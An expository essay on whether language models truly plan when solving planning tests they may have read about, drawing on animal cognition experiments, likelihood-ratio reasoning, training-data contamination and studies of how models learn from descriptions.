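# Testing for planning in language models that may have read about the tests

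## What does a planning test measure, and why does prior reading matter?

A planning test is an experiment that tests whether a subject chooses its actions by working out their consequences. Psychologists designed most such tests for young children and for animals such as apes and crows. Researchers now also give them to language models, the programs behind chatbots like ChatGPT and Claude. This creates a problem the designers did not face, because a language model learns from text, much of it from the internet, and the internet contains descriptions of the tests, their solutions and their published results.

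### The spoon test

The psychologist Endel Tulving took the best-known planning test from an Estonian children's story in 2005. A girl dreams that she is at a friend's birthday party, where the guests get chocolate pudding, her favourite. Everybody needs their own spoon, but she hasn't brought one and can only watch the others eat. The next evening she takes a spoon to bed. According to *A spoon full of studies helps the comparison go down* (2014), a review of the experiments that followed, Tulving believed that only humans can relive past events and imagine future ones. He offered the story as the model for a test that would disprove this claim if an animal passed a comparable version.

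Experimenters have since given the story a standard laboratory form. Atance, Ayson and Martin-Ordas (2023), in *Moving beyond “Spoon” tasks*, describe the version for children. A child meets a problem she cannot solve, such as a locked box with stickers inside. She spends time in another room, learns that she will go back, and chooses one object to take with her from several, including the key to the box.

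For a language model, the same situation has to become a piece of text. It might run like this:

> Last night you went to a party where the hosts served chocolate pudding. Guests had to bring their own spoons. You had none, so you couldn't eat the pudding. Tonight the same hosts are giving another party with the same pudding. Before you leave home you may put one thing in your bag: a balloon, a spoon, a pencil or a ribbon. Which do you take?

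Any current model would probably answer "the spoon". The written test does lose part of the original, however. *Neuroscientist’s Behavioral Toolbox for Studying Episodic-Like Memory* explains that Tulving wanted the subject to prepare the tool for use in another place and without help from present cues, but here the pudding and the spoon appear a few lines apart. Even if the prompt is good enough, at least three quite different processes could have produced the right answer.

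### Three routes to the right answer

*Task recall* means giving a right answer from stored information about the task or its solution, without working out consequences. *Children's mental time travel into the future* (Ayson and Atance, 2024), the 2014 review and the 2023 article all print Tulving's story in full and are free to read online. A model trained on pages like these may have stored the link between a party, a pudding, a choice of objects and the answer "spoon". It could then answer correctly without working out anything about what will happen at tonight's party.

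A *learned routine* is a general procedure, acquired in training, that solves a whole class of tasks without comparing alternatives. A very simple one could solve the spoon prompt by finding the activity in the story and naming the object people use for it. It would answer "spoon" for pudding, "key" for a locked box and "umbrella" for rain. Because this also works on unpublished versions, it does not depend on having read Tulving. Atance and colleagues report the same worry about children, who may pass by using an association such as "keys open locks".

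A child can pass an ordinary spoon test without planning, by picking the thing that worked before. The University of St Andrews' *Are four-year-olds able to plan for the future?* describes an experiment in which that strategy can fail. Researchers taught children to work two vending machines, one with a triangular token and one with a square token, and then took the triangle machine away. Later the children could choose between a triangle, a square and another shape. Most of the five- to seven-year-olds took the square, which they could still use. The four-year-olds took the triangle as often as the square.

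*Online planning* means choosing an action during the task by working out what several possible actions would lead to. For example, you work out that if you pack the balloon, the pencil or the ribbon, you will go without pudding again, but if you pack the spoon, you will be able to eat it. You choose the spoon because of this comparison, which would have come out differently if the prompt had said that the hosts now provide spoons.

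All three routes use memory. Even a planner has to know that people eat pudding with spoons. In planning, the subject retrieves facts and still has to work out an answer from them, whereas in task recall it retrieves the answer itself. This distinction is not perfectly sharp. Sion (2026), in *Before the Choice*, describes systems that store predictions about which situations tend to follow from which, and consult these when choosing, without simulating every path afresh. Such a system can choose flexibly between outcomes, but it did much of the working out earlier. Under the definition above it falls just short of online planning, though a reasonable person could draw the line elsewhere.

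An answer doesn't show how it was produced. Sion gives the example of an observer who sees an agent turn left at a junction. The agent may have considered both paths, repeated a stored response to a familiar sight, or followed some local rule, and the turn looks the same in each case. Rane and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Principles of Animal Cognition to Improve LLM Evaluations*, describe a real example from animal research, an early study in which chimpanzees saw a picture and then had to pick the matching one from a set. They got more than 90 per cent right, but control conditions showed that they had learned 17 separate rules for what to pick in particular situations instead of learning to match.

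A planning test measures only how often a subject makes the choice a planner would make. Concluding that the subject is planning also requires ruling out every *rival explanation*, meaning any account of its success that does not involve online planning.

Failures also need careful interpretation. Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz (2025), in *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers*, describe early studies that concluded dogs could not keep track of hidden objects. In fact, the container used to move the object had distracted the dogs. They give arithmetic as an example from language models. Models receive text in chunks, and a long number may be split awkwardly, so some wrong sums reflect the chunking rather than a lack of numerical ability. A model might likewise fail a spoon test because of its wording.

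### What a model stores and what it receives

Task recall and learned routines could come from the way developers make a language model. The model is a network of simple processing units, and its *weights* are the strengths of the connections between them. In *pretraining*, developers have the network repeatedly predict the next word in an immense amount of text from across the internet. When a prediction is wrong, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the right word more likely. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an overview of general-purpose AI, this stage takes weeks or months and uses billions or trillions of examples.

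Whatever the network retains from a page consists of small changes spread across its weights and mixed with the changes from every other page, so nobody can simply inspect a model to find out whether it contains Tulving's story. When people say a model has "read" a text, they mean that the text was in its training data and may have left such changes.

In the next stage, *post-training*, developers train the network further on examples of good answers, or let it attempt tasks and reward the attempts that succeed. The reward method suits mathematics and programming especially well because a computer can check the results. Task recall probably comes from pretraining, and learned routines probably come from long practice on checkable tasks, though either stage could produce either one.

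After training, a model's weights normally stay fixed while people use it, but the *prompt*, the text it receives to respond to, changes from one use to the next. In the spoon example, the prompt supplies last night's disappointment and the four objects. The weights supply the fact that people eat pudding with spoons, and possibly the story from Tulving's paper. Models can also learn a procedure from examples in the prompt, without any change to their weights. *Machine Psychology* (Hagendorff, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2024) discusses this ability, which is usually called in-context learning. An experimenter who puts a solved example before the test question may therefore be teaching the model a routine as well as giving it instructions.

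Many recent models also write intermediate text, called a *reasoning trace* or "chain of thought", before they answer. The safety report illustrates this with a riddle about something that is dark in the morning light, lives up high until someone grinds it, and sits dry until someone drowns it. A model without a reasoning trace answered "sugar cube" and defended the answer line by line. A reasoning model considered a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, checked each against the clues, and chose the coffee bean.

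The second response reads like a comparison of alternatives. It might be a record of planning, but a model trained on many worked solutions could also write such a comparison around an answer already stored in its weights.

### Domain and instance

Researchers on automated planning distinguish between a *domain* and an *instance*. A domain is a set of rules that define which actions exist and what they do, and an instance is one problem posed under those rules. Saying that a model "knows the task" blurs this distinction. *Language Models as Higher-Order Planning Formalizers* (2026) includes the distinction in its instructions to the model, with one description for the general world and another for the specific objects, the starting state and the goals.

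The standard example is Blocksworld, in which a hand rearranges blocks on a table. The hand holds one block at a time and can only take a block that has nothing on it. *PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022), a set of planning problems for language models, represents a problem as a triple ⟨D, I, G⟩, where D is the domain, I the initial state and G the goal. Blocksworld has four actions: pick up a block from the table, put a block down on the table, stack a block on another, and unstack a block from another. Each action has preconditions, which must be true before it, and effects, which are the facts it makes true or false. For instance, to put a block down, the hand must be holding it. Afterwards, the block is on the table with nothing on top of it, and the hand is empty.

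Now for an instance. The red block sits on the blue one and the yellow block sits on the orange one, with blue and orange on the table. The goal is to have orange on red. Four actions are enough:

1. Unstack yellow from orange.
2. Put yellow down.
3. Pick up orange.
4. Stack orange on red.

In an updated version of their paper, Valmeekam and colleagues gave this instance to GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. The model produced a plan with six actions. After putting yellow down, it took red off blue and set it on the table, which was unnecessary, then picked up orange and stacked it on red. The plan is valid, so the checking program counted it as a success. A routine such as "take every stack apart, then build the goal" would produce the same plan. This suggests that GPT-4 may have followed such a routine but does not establish it, because the prompt had not asked for the shortest plan,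 and a planner that does not try to minimize length could have produced the same six steps.

Other instances keep the rules and change everything else. A prompt in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) has b1 on b4 on b2, with b3 by itself, and a goal that includes getting b2 onto b1 and b4 onto b3. Four labelled blocks can be arranged in 73 ways, and ten blocks in nearly 59 million. A model could have been trained on thousands of textbooks and lecture notes that cover Blocksworld and still receive an instance that has never appeared anywhere. Task recall in the strict sense would not help it solve that instance, but a learned routine would, because the routine applies throughout the domain.

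The spoon test also has a domain and instances. In its domain, you will go to another place, you may take one object, and you cannot get that object there. Pudding with a spoon is one instance, and a locked box with a key is another. Changing the pudding to soup makes a new instance, but the domain is just as familiar as before.

### What the animal lacks and the model may have

Experimenters usually train an animal to use the tool before a spoon test, and critics have long suspected that some animals choose the tool only because they value it more than the other objects. *New Caledonian crows plan for specific future tool use* addresses this concern. Unlike an ape or crow, a language model may have read about the test, including Tulving's story, the list of objects and a sentence stating which object is correct. Psychologists call an animal a *naive subject* if it has no earlier experience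 of the task. For a language model, the term must also mean having no earlier information about the task. *Exposure* is anything in a model's training that carries such information.

Prior exposure to a test can weaken the evidence that correct choices provide for planning. Suppose a subject must choose among four objects, and that a planner always chooses correctly while a subject that does not plan chooses at random. One correct choice then favours planning by four to one, and five independent correct choices favour it by 4⁵, or about a thousand to one. But a subject that has stored the answer also chooses correctly every time, so the ratio between planning and recall stays at one to one however many trials are run. Real subjects are less consistent than this, but more trials of the same test still cannot separate planning from recall.

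Tighter control of the testing session cannot remove the effects of prior reading. The classic warning from animal psychology is Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's face. The psychologist Oscar Pfungst exposed this in 1907, using, among other methods, questioners who did not know the answer. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist, retells the case in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, an essay based on a lecture she gave in 2025. Pfungst could cut off the horse's help because it came during the test, whereas a model gets its help in training, often months before anyone thinks of running the experiment.

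Hagendorff and colleagues complain that many studies give models published psychology tests without changing the wording or order of the tasks, so the models have probably seen the same or very similar items before. They ask for new wordings, characters and actions. Mitchell adds that even without having seen the exact text, a model can piece together an answer from similar questions and answers. The planning researcher Subbarao Kambhampati calls this approximate retrieval. Outsiders often cannot check what a model has read, because developers publish little about how they train their most advanced models.

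### Two questions that do not settle each other

Discussions of these tests often confuse whether a model has seen a test, which is about its history, with whether it plans when it takes the test, which is about what happens between prompt and answer. Both can be true of the same model, so showing one does not rule out the other.

A model that has certainly read Tulving's story may recall the answer, or it may work through the consequences of taking each object, just as a psychology student who knows the story by heart can still think about what to pack for a party. If there is evidence that a model has read the story, a correct answer no longer supports the claim that it planned, but the evidence does not show that it didn't plan.

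If a model has certainly never encountered the story or anything written about it, task recall is ruled out, which is a real gain. But the model can still answer "spoon" by naming the object that goes with the activity. It doesn't need to have read about the test to do this, just as the chimpanzees didn't need to have read about matching tests. A perfect search of the training data would show an experimenter which stored answers to worry about, but the experimenter would still have to find out how the model chose.

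## Why must an animal be new to the task?

Animals can't tell us how they made a choice, so animal psychologists infer planning by elimination. They list the processes that could have produced the right choice and design the test so that every process except planning should fail. If an animal succeeds, they conclude that it planned. The animal must be new to the task because many rival explanations rely on what it has learned from earlier rewards in the same task or a similar one.

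Suddendorf and Corballis (2007), in *The evolution of foresight*, list the explanations an experimenter has to exclude before crediting an animal with mental time travel, the ability to relive past events and imagine future ones. The list contains chance, inborn tendencies such as hoarding food for a winter the animal has never experienced, and two simpler ways of looking ahead. The animal may have learned to respond to a signal, as when it salivates at a sound that regularly precedes food, or it may apply general knowledge without picturing any particular event. Online planning demands less than mental time travel, and a subject that worked out the consequences of its options from general knowledge alone would qualify. A test of planning therefore has to exclude everything on the list except general knowledge. Excluding these explanations is evidence of planning only if the list is complete,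 as the chimpanzees with their 17 rules showed.

### How much a pass is worth

Elimination is rarely complete, so it helps to restate the argument in terms of probability. The weight of a pass as evidence is a likelihood ratio:

> P(pass | planning) / P(pass | rival)

The numerator is the probability that a planner would pass, and the denominator is the probability that a subject would pass if the rival explanation were true. Your odds on planning after a pass are your odds before the test multiplied by this ratio.

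The same behaviour can be weak or strong evidence of planning, depending on how often a subject trained by reward would also pass the test. Suppose, for illustration, that a planner passes 90 per cent of the time and you start out 50 per cent confident that the animal plans. If a subject trained by reward would pass 85 per cent of the time, the ratio is 0.9 / 0.85, or about 1.06, and a pass raises your confidence to 51 per cent. If that subject would pass only 5 per cent of the time, the ratio is 18 and a pass raises your confidence to 95 per cent.

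When there are several rival explanations for a pass, the result can look like stronger evidence of planning than it is. Suppose the probabilities before the test are 50 per cent for planning, 25 per cent for learning from reward and 25 per cent for blind luck, and the chances of passing under each are 0.9, 0.85 and 0.05. After a pass, the probability of planning rises to 67 per cent. Nearly all of that gain comes from making luck less likely, as its probability falls to 2 per cent. Planning was twice as likely as learning from reward before the test, and is 2.1 times as likely afterwards.

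An animal can also be too new to the task. A crow that has never seen a stone release food from a box cannot work out that it should bring a stone. A planner would then do no better than a guesser, and the ratio would again be close to one. The experimenter needs an animal that knows what the objects do but has not already earned food by making the choice being tested.

### Four requirements

In 2010 Suddendorf and Corballis turned their list into requirements for an experiment. Redshaw and Suddendorf (2013), in *Foresight beyond the very next event*, summarize them along these lines:

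1. Each subject gets a single trial, so that it cannot learn the right choice from rewards during the test.
2. The problem is new, so that the subject cannot have learned the right choice beforehand.
3. The subject chooses at a different time and place from the problem, so that nothing in view can prompt the answer.
4. The experiment uses problems from several domains, here meaning broad areas such as feeding and tool use, so that a specialized ability in one area cannot explain the result.

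Food-storing birds show why the last requirement is needed. A jay that stores food for tomorrow might be planning, or it might have an inborn talent that is useful only for storing food. A well-known ape experiment did not meet the requirement about time and place because, according to *A spoon full of studies helps the comparison go down*, the apes picked their tools with the apparatus in view.

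Redshaw and Suddendorf tested 24 four-year-olds in a way that meets all four conditions. In one problem, the child opened a box with a square key, then found that the key did not work on a second box, which had a triangular keyhole. In the other, the child fed a toy strawberry to a tiger puppet, then met an elephant puppet that liked bananas, but had no bananas to give it. After 15 minutes of games in another room, the child chose one of six objects to put in a bucket, which would go back to the first room when a five-minute sand-timer ran out. Each child did this once. Twelve of the 24 chose the right object, compared with the four expected from guessing. Six children explained their choice by the object's later use, and all six were correct. Of the other 18, six chose correctly, which is not clearly better than guessing.

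Even here, the problem was only partly new. The children had just learned how shaped keys work, and most had presumably known about bananas for years. The experimenter also told them where they would be going and when, and had them repeat it.

The four requirements do not rule out every other explanation, since a child may still take the key just because keys open boxes. *It is about time* (Martin-Ordas, 2020) describes a two-step version of the test that deals with this problem. Children had to get a key, use it to reach some marbles, and then take the marbles to a game. Four-year-olds chose the key, but only five-year-olds could also say what order they had to visit the rooms in.

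### What earlier reward can do

It may seem that simple learning from reward could never make an animal pick up a tool now for use an hour later, since picking it up brings no food. Lind (2018), in *What can associative learning do for planning?*, showed that it can, using a model with two kinds of stored value. One, written v(S→B), is the estimated value of doing B in situation S. The other, w(S), is the value of being in situation S at all. Whenever the animal does B in S and ends up in a new situation S′, both values move part of the way towards the value of S′:

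> Δv(S→B) = α [u(S′) + w(S′) − v(S→B)]
>
> Δw(S) = α [u(S′) + w(S′) − w(S)]

Here Δ means "change in", and α is the learning rate, a number between 0 and 1. Lind lets each rule have its own rate but uses the same rate for both in the simulations. The inborn value u(S′) is high for food and zero for a plastic box. The box can still gain a value w by leading to food, a process psychologists call conditioned reinforcement. Trainers use the same effect when they sound a clicker before each piece of food. The click becomes rewarding, and a rabbit will learn new behaviour just to hear it.

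Now suppose an ape picks up a tool, carries it to an apparatus and uses it to get food. The learning rate is 0.5, the food is worth 8, and all other values start at 0. On the first trial, taking the tool leads to an apparatus that is still worth 0, so the value of taking the tool stays at 0. Using the tool then produces food, and the value of the apparatus rises from 0 to 4, halfway to 8. On the second trial, taking the tool leads to an apparatus worth 4, so the value of taking the tool rises from 0 to 2, halfway to 4. The value of the apparatus then rises to 6. On the third trial, the value of taking the tool rises from 2 to 4, halfway to 6.

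Lind turns values into choices by giving each option a probability proportional to exp(βv), where β controls how strictly the animal follows the values. With β = 1, Lind's own setting, and three useless objects that stay at zero, the figures are:

| After trial | Value of the apparatus | Value of taking the tool | Probability of choosing the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 25% |
| 2 | 6 | 2 | 71% |
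| 3 | 7 | 4 | 95% |

The value of taking the tool went up because of what taking it had led to before, and no part of this calculation represents the tool's later use.

Lind applied the model to two of the best-known animal studies. In Mulcahy and Call's 2006 study, orangutans and bonobos learned to get food with a tube or a hook. They then chose between the working tool and useless objects, waited elsewhere for an hour or overnight, and returned to the apparatus. The apes had at least 11 training trials with the tube and five with the hook, followed by up to 16 test trials in each experiment. In *Ravens parallel great apes in flexible planning for tool-use and bartering* (Kabadayi and Osvath, 2017), the birds learned to drop a stone into an apparatus or to hand a bottle cap to a person. They had 35 training trials with the cap and a chance to find out that the other objects were useless.

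Lind simulated 500 subjects going through these procedures, with a learning rate of 0.2 and food worth 6. The simulated animals chose the working tools well above chance, and the simulated ravens did better than the simulated apes, as the real ones had. When Lind removed the w values and left only the first rule, the simulated animals no longer learned to choose the tools.

The model even reproduced a result that Kabadayi and Osvath had used against this kind of explanation. When they put a small piece of food among the objects, the ravens chose the tool or the cap instead on about 74 per cent of trials if the larger reward was 15 minutes away, and on every trial if it was available immediately. Kabadayi and Osvath took this to mean that the ravens considered the delay. In the simulation, choices improved without the delay because every correct choice led immediately to food.

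The simulations do not fully match the animals' results. The simulated ravens did worse than the real ones with the stone, and the model did badly on the last ape experiment, in which food appeared without the ape having to use the tool. Lind also had to guess at parts of the animals' history, including how often the ravens had found the useless objects unrewarding. The simulations cannot show that the apes and ravens learned this way, but they do make the denominator of the likelihood ratio high for these two studies, so success in them is weak evidence of planning.

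### Single trials and first trials

An animal can learn the right choice before the test or during it, and limiting the test to one trial prevents only the learning during it. Kabadayi and Osvath reported that on the very first trial of each kind, eight trials in all, their ravens chose the right object every time. With four objects to choose from, that would happen by luck about once in 65,000 times. Kabadayi and Osvath concluded that habit could not explain the result. The birds could not have formed a habit during the test, but they could have formed one in training, where they had already earned food with these objects. A bird at the 95 per cent level in the table above would choose correctly in all eight trials about two times in three.

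The 2014 review of spoon tests calls the single-trial requirement unrealistic. Children usually get one trial and apes get between 14 and 17, but nobody can tell an ape what is about to happen, so on its first trial it has no reason to expect to return to the apparatus. The review also argues that the apes' results do not look like learning from reward. Such learning should produce fairly uniform scores, but the orangutans' and bonobos' scores ranged from 13 to 94 per cent. It should also make scores fall over the trials, because taking the tool never brings food at once. In one study, monkeys, which are good at this kind of learning, had no successes in 17 trials each.

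Lind's model contradicts the prediction that scores would fall. In the worked example, the value of taking the tool rises even though taking it never brings food at once. The spread in scores does not seem decisive either, since animals with different histories and learning rates would also score differently. The monkeys' failure is harder to explain away, although the review itself allows that something about their test situation, rather than a lack of foresight, might have caused it.

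I think the practical objection still stands, because an animal that does not know what comes next cannot prepare for it.

To get around this, researchers can either give the animal tools it has never handled or teach it the order of events with one problem and then test it with different ones. Osvath and Osvath used the first method with chimpanzees and an orangutan in 2008, and Martin-Ordas considers their results very hard to explain by association alone. Suddendorf and two colleagues disputed each of the experiments, and *Great ape foresight is looking great* (Osvath, 2010) responds to their objections.

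### Crows with two new problems

*New Caledonian crows plan for specific future tool use* takes the second approach. Its team included researchers who had disagreed in print about whether animals plan, and they registered the design in advance. The crows first learned to use three tools, each with its own apparatus. They used a stick to get food out of a tube, a stone to release food from a platform inside a box, and a hook to make a dispenser deliver food by dropping it into a slot.

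The crows then learned the order of events, using only the tube. A crow saw the tube with food in it for one minute and moved to the next compartment. Five minutes later it could take one of five things from a tray: the stick, the stone, the hook, a ball or some food. Ten minutes after that, the door opened and it could go back to the tube. The best choice was the stick when the tube held meat, which crows like, and the tray offered only a bit of apple, but it was the meat when the two foods were swapped. This training taught the crows what Redshaw and Suddendorf's experimenter could tell a child in a few sentences. Of the nine crows that started, three never mastered the tools and two more failed to learn the sequence. The other four needed 20 to 25 trials.

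In the test, these four crows saw either the platform or the dispenser instead of the tube. They had used both before, but never in this sequence. The stone was the correct choice only after they saw the platform, and the hook only after they saw the dispenser. Each crow had five trials of each kind, in alternation. The crows chose correctly in 9, 7, 7 and 3 of their 10 trials, compared with an average of 2 for picking at random among the five objects.

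The paper gives five correct choices as the threshold for beating chance, with a probability of 0.026. That is the probability of getting exactly five right. The probability of five or more, which is the figure a significance test needs, is:

> P(X ≥ 5) = Σ C(10, k) × 0.2ᵏ × 0.8¹⁰⁻ᵏ for k = 5 to 10 = 0.033

This is still below the usual limit of 0.05, so the slip doesn't change the conclusion. Seven or more correct choices would happen by chance less than once in a thousand tries.

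A fixed preference for one object is a more worrying alternative explanation than random choice. A crow that always took the stick, which had earned it the most food in the training sequence, would score 0, but one that always took the stone would score 5 and so reach the threshold without planning. In Lind's model, choices depend on the stored values of the objects on offer, and the tray was the same whichever apparatus the crow had seen. Stored values alone could therefore produce an average of about 5 at best, and three of the crows scored higher.

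How strongly a score supports planning depends on the alternative explanation. A planner that got 80 per cent of its choices right would be 256 times as likely to score 7 as a crow choosing at random among five objects, but only 1.7 times as likely as a crow that has stopped choosing the stick and picks at random between the stone and the hook. For a score of 9, the second ratio is about 27, so the best crow provides much stronger evidence of planning than the two that scored 7.

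The crows' success has other possible explanations. Because the two problems alternated, a crow could have done well by switching tools every time, but its score should then have improved as it picked up the pattern, and the experimenters found no such improvement. A crow might also have learned to associate each apparatus with its tool during the early training. Seeing the platform would then bring the stone to mind, and the crow would need to remember it for only five minutes. The experimenters think this is unlikely, given the delays, but do not claim to have ruled it out. They suggest a control in which the crow watches someone remove or destroy the apparatus before it chooses. A crow that plans should then take the apple, while one relying on the association would still take the stone.

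### Must the parts be new, or only their combination?

The crows knew every tool and apparatus before the test, and only the combination was new. A study of pigeons at Harvard shows how far an animal can get with familiar parts. In *'Insight' in the pigeon*, Epstein, Kirshnit and colleagues (1984) gave the birds a problem that the psychologist Wolfgang Köhler had made famous with chimpanzees, in which a banana hangs out of reach and a box stands some distance away.

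Epstein and colleagues taught each pigeon the parts of the task separately. It learned to push a box towards a green spot on the wall, with no banana present. It also learned to climb onto a fixed box and peck a small toy banana above it. It then spent time alone with the banana out of reach until it stopped jumping and flying at it. In the test, the pigeon saw the banana and a movable box together for the first time. The first three birds turned back and forth between them, apparently puzzled, and then rather suddenly pushed the box towards the banana, stopped underneath, climbed up and pecked. A fourth did the same once the experimenters dimmed the bright filming lights.

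Birds that lacked one of the skills did much worse. Two that had never learned to climb only stretched towards the banana, and two that had never learned to push left the box where it was. Two that had learned to push, but not towards anything, shoved the box around the chamber, and one of them ended up under the banana after more than 14 minutes. Epstein later put the box behind a door, and a pigeon that had separately learned to open doors solved that problem too (*The Spontaneous Interconnection of Four Repertoires of Behavior in a Pigeon*, 1987).

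Epstein and colleagues call the solution novel because nobody had rewarded a bird for pushing the box towards the banana. But they explain it without assuming that the birds planned. Pushing happened to bring the box under the banana, and in training the birds had climbed and pecked when they saw the box there. They admit that they do not fully know why the birds pushed the box towards the banana.

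Cook and Fowler (2013), in *'Insight' in pigeons*, tested this explanation against planning. They first repeated the original result with two pigeons, which solved the problem in 128 and 166 seconds, one of them only after a failed attempt and some retraining. Then they offered two boxes, a flat one that a pigeon could stand on and one with a funnel and metal spikes on top. Pushing either box had earned the birds equal amounts of food, so a bird that understood what the box was for should have moved only the flat one. One pigeon pushed both around and never reached the banana. Another reached it in all three of its tests, but mostly after moving both boxes, although it needed just 24 seconds when only the flat box was there. This bird could tell the boxes apart, because it learned to move only one of them when Cook and Fowler rewarded it for doing so. With so few birds the result is suggestive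 at best, but it fits Epstein's explanation better than planning.

The parts of the task, then, do not have to be new, and if they were, a planner would have nothing to work with. A new combination rules out a stored solution to the whole problem, but familiar actions can still follow one another without planning when each one produces the situation that prompts the next. The test is much more informative when the wrong option has brought the animal as much reward as the right one, as with Cook and Fowler's boxes.

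### What the experimenters knew about their animals

All of these animals had learned something relevant before their tests, and most also had earlier experience with people or experiments. The crows had taken part in several experiments before they learned about tubes and platforms. People had raised the ravens by hand, and most of Epstein's pigeons had worked in laboratories before, though never on a problem like this. The pigeon that reached the banana in all three of Cook and Fowler's two-box tests was new to experiments, but it spent several weeks learning to move boxes and peck at the banana before the first test.

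The experimenters did have a good record of the relevant experience. They knew which objects had led to food, with which apparatus and roughly how often, and they could change that experience to see what difference it made. Epstein and colleagues could leave climbing out of the training, and Cook and Fowler could make two boxes equally rewarding. But the record was never complete. Lind had to assume starting values for the apes and ravens, and Köhler knew so little about what his chimpanzees had done with boxes before he tested them that psychologists were still arguing over his results decades later.

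## What may a model have learned about a test before taking it?

Kabadayi and Osvath reported that each of their ravens had 35 training trials with the bottle cap. Nobody has a comparable record for a language model. Even its developers may not know which pages in the training data mention the spoon test. Researchers can still work out which kinds of text would help a model pass, how much each would help, and how to check whether the model has read it.

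### Five kinds of exposure

If a biscuit replaces the ribbon in the pudding party example, the right answer is still the spoon. The table lists five kinds of exposure, starting with the one that helps on the fewest prompts.

| Kind of exposure | Example | What a model could then answer without planning |
|---|---|---|
| The exact item | A file containing this prompt and the answer "spoon" | This prompt |
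| A description of the paradigm with its solution | An article that retells Tulving's story and explains the right choice | Any version that the model connects with the story |
| The general lesson | "Take the tool, not the snack" | Any version that offers a tool and a snack |
| Worked solutions with the same structure | Puzzles about what to pack for a trip, with the reasoning written out | Most versions, whatever the objects |
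| Direct training on the task type | Thousands of generated packing problems, with a reward for each right answer | Most versions, and more reliably |

Only the first two depend on someone having published the test. The general lesson could come from a newspaper story about clever ravens, and packing puzzles could come from any source. The order is rough, because a lesson can also mislead. In the crows' training, the meat on the tray was sometimes the best choice, so a model that always took the tool would have got those trials wrong.

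Direct training is the hardest kind of prior exposure to interpret. A reward strengthens whatever process produced the right answer, which could be a learned routine or a real comparison of consequences. A model that has practised on thousands of packing problems may therefore have learned to plan or only to follow a routine, and you can't tell which just from knowing that it practised.

A model may have learned about a test from more than contamination in the narrow sense, which is the presence of test items or their answers in the training data. *Excess Separability* (2026), a paper on detecting contamination, uses the word more broadly to include verbatim copies, paraphrases, source documents without the question, and later discussions of a test. It points out that these raise scores in different ways and by different amounts.

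Published test material has ended up in the training data of at least one model, Claude Opus 4, according to a report by its developer, Anthropic. Researchers had released about 150,000 transcripts of a safety experiment in which a fictional chicken company, Jones Foods, supposedly helped train the model being tested. The transcripts got into the pretraining data without the instructions that explained the fiction. An early version of Claude Opus 4 then sometimes mentioned Jones Foods without being asked about it, mostly when a prompt used the experiment's formatting or concerned animal welfare. Further training removed most of this behaviour, but Anthropic concluded that it could no longer rely on tests related to that experiment to evaluate this model.

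### How a description can become behaviour

An article about the spoon test can help a model with the party prompt only if the model connects the prompt with what it read, recalls the right choice and then makes it, because the article doesn't show anyone answering that prompt.

In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) tested whether a model can act on descriptions it read in training. They invented seven chatbots with simple habits. Pangolin, for instance, answers in German, and Aardvark responds to a country with its international calling code. They then fine-tuned GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020, which means they trained the finished model a little further on a small set of texts. These texts described the chatbots but contained no examples of their answers. In the test, the model received a question and a chatbot's name, and had to answer as that chatbot would,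 without writing any reasoning first.

Before the fine-tuning, GPT-3 got 2 per cent right. After training on 300 identical copies of each description, it got at most 6 per cent, which Berglund and colleagues attributed to noise in the scoring. With 300 different paraphrases of each description, it got 17 per cent. Examples of other chatbots at work did not help without the paraphrases. In a harder version, the prompt mentioned only "Latent's AI assistant", so the model had to combine two facts from separate texts, that Latent released Pangolin and that Pangolin answers in German. The best model scored 9 per cent.

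These scores are low, and the models are old. The effect of paraphrasing matters more for planning tests, because psychologists have retold Tulving's story many times in their own words. These retellings are more like the 300 paraphrases than the 300 copies. Berglund and colleagues also found that reciting a description is easier than acting on it, and that even their smallest models learned to recite.

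*Programming by Backprop* (Cook, Sapora and colleagues, 2025) examines what else the training data must contain. The researchers generated short arithmetic programs and gave them invented names so that no model could know them in advance. They first trained a model from the Qwen3 family on the code of 100 programs, together with examples of what those programs compute. They then trained it on the code of 100 more programs without examples. The model ran this second set correctly 37 per cent of the time, while either stage alone gave poor results or none. The model therefore had to learn from other cases how instructions relate to behaviour before it could learn a procedure by reading it. After that, the code of one program could teach it as much as 100 worked examples.

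Internet text contains many instructions alongside examples of people following them, so pretraining may supply something like the first stage, though the experiment does not test this. The models in Cook and colleagues' study were still less reliable with a program they had trained on than with one in the prompt.

Whether a model uses what it has read also depends on the prompt. *Latent learning* (Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues, 2025) argues that models mostly apply information from training when the current task cues it, directly or by association. A model trained on "Plato taught Aristotle" may fail to answer "Who taught Aristotle?", but it answers easily if the sentence is in the prompt. The paper contrasts this with rats that explored a maze when they were neither hungry nor thirsty. The rats ignored the food and water they passed, but when they later became hungry or thirsty, they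 went straight to the right place.

The party prompt mentions pudding, a party and a missing spoon, so a model that has read Tulving's story would probably connect the prompt to it. The model might not make the connection if the prompt were about astronauts and oxygen valves.

Stories can also change how modern models behave. Anthropic reported in 2026 that it had trained Claude on fictional stories about AIs behaving admirably and on documents about the principles it wants Claude to follow. Although these texts resembled ordinary pretraining documents more than demonstrations, Claude behaved better in tests where it could take actions, and the improvement survived later training with rewards. None of these studies used a planning test, but together they make it plausible that a model could choose the spoon because it has read about a girl who did.

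### Stored answers and stored procedures

If a description can supply an answer, the next thing to find out is how often models draw on such texts when they seem to reason. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, traced particular answers back to the pretraining documents that had made them more likely. The direct method would be to remove one document, train the model again and see how its answer changes, but nobody can afford to do that for millions of documents. They used influence functions, which estimate the result without retraining:

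> I(x) = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(x, θ)

Here x is a document, θ is the model's weights, and f is the log-probability the model gives to its answer. The term ∇L(x, θ) measures how the model's error on the document depends on each weight, and ∇f(θ) measures the same for the answer's log-probability. The term H⁻¹ uses the curvature of the training error to correct for some weights being easier to shift than others. A high score means that training on the document made the answer more likely.

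Ruis and colleagues applied this to two models from the company Cohere, with 7 and 35 billion weights. They scored 5 million pretraining documents for each of 40 factual questions, such as the height of the tallest mountain, and 40 reasoning questions, such as (7 − 4) × 7. They then looked for the answer in the 500 most influential documents for each question:

| | 7-billion model | 35-billion model |
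|---|---|---|
| Factual questions | 55% | 30% |
| Reasoning questions | 7.4% | 0% |

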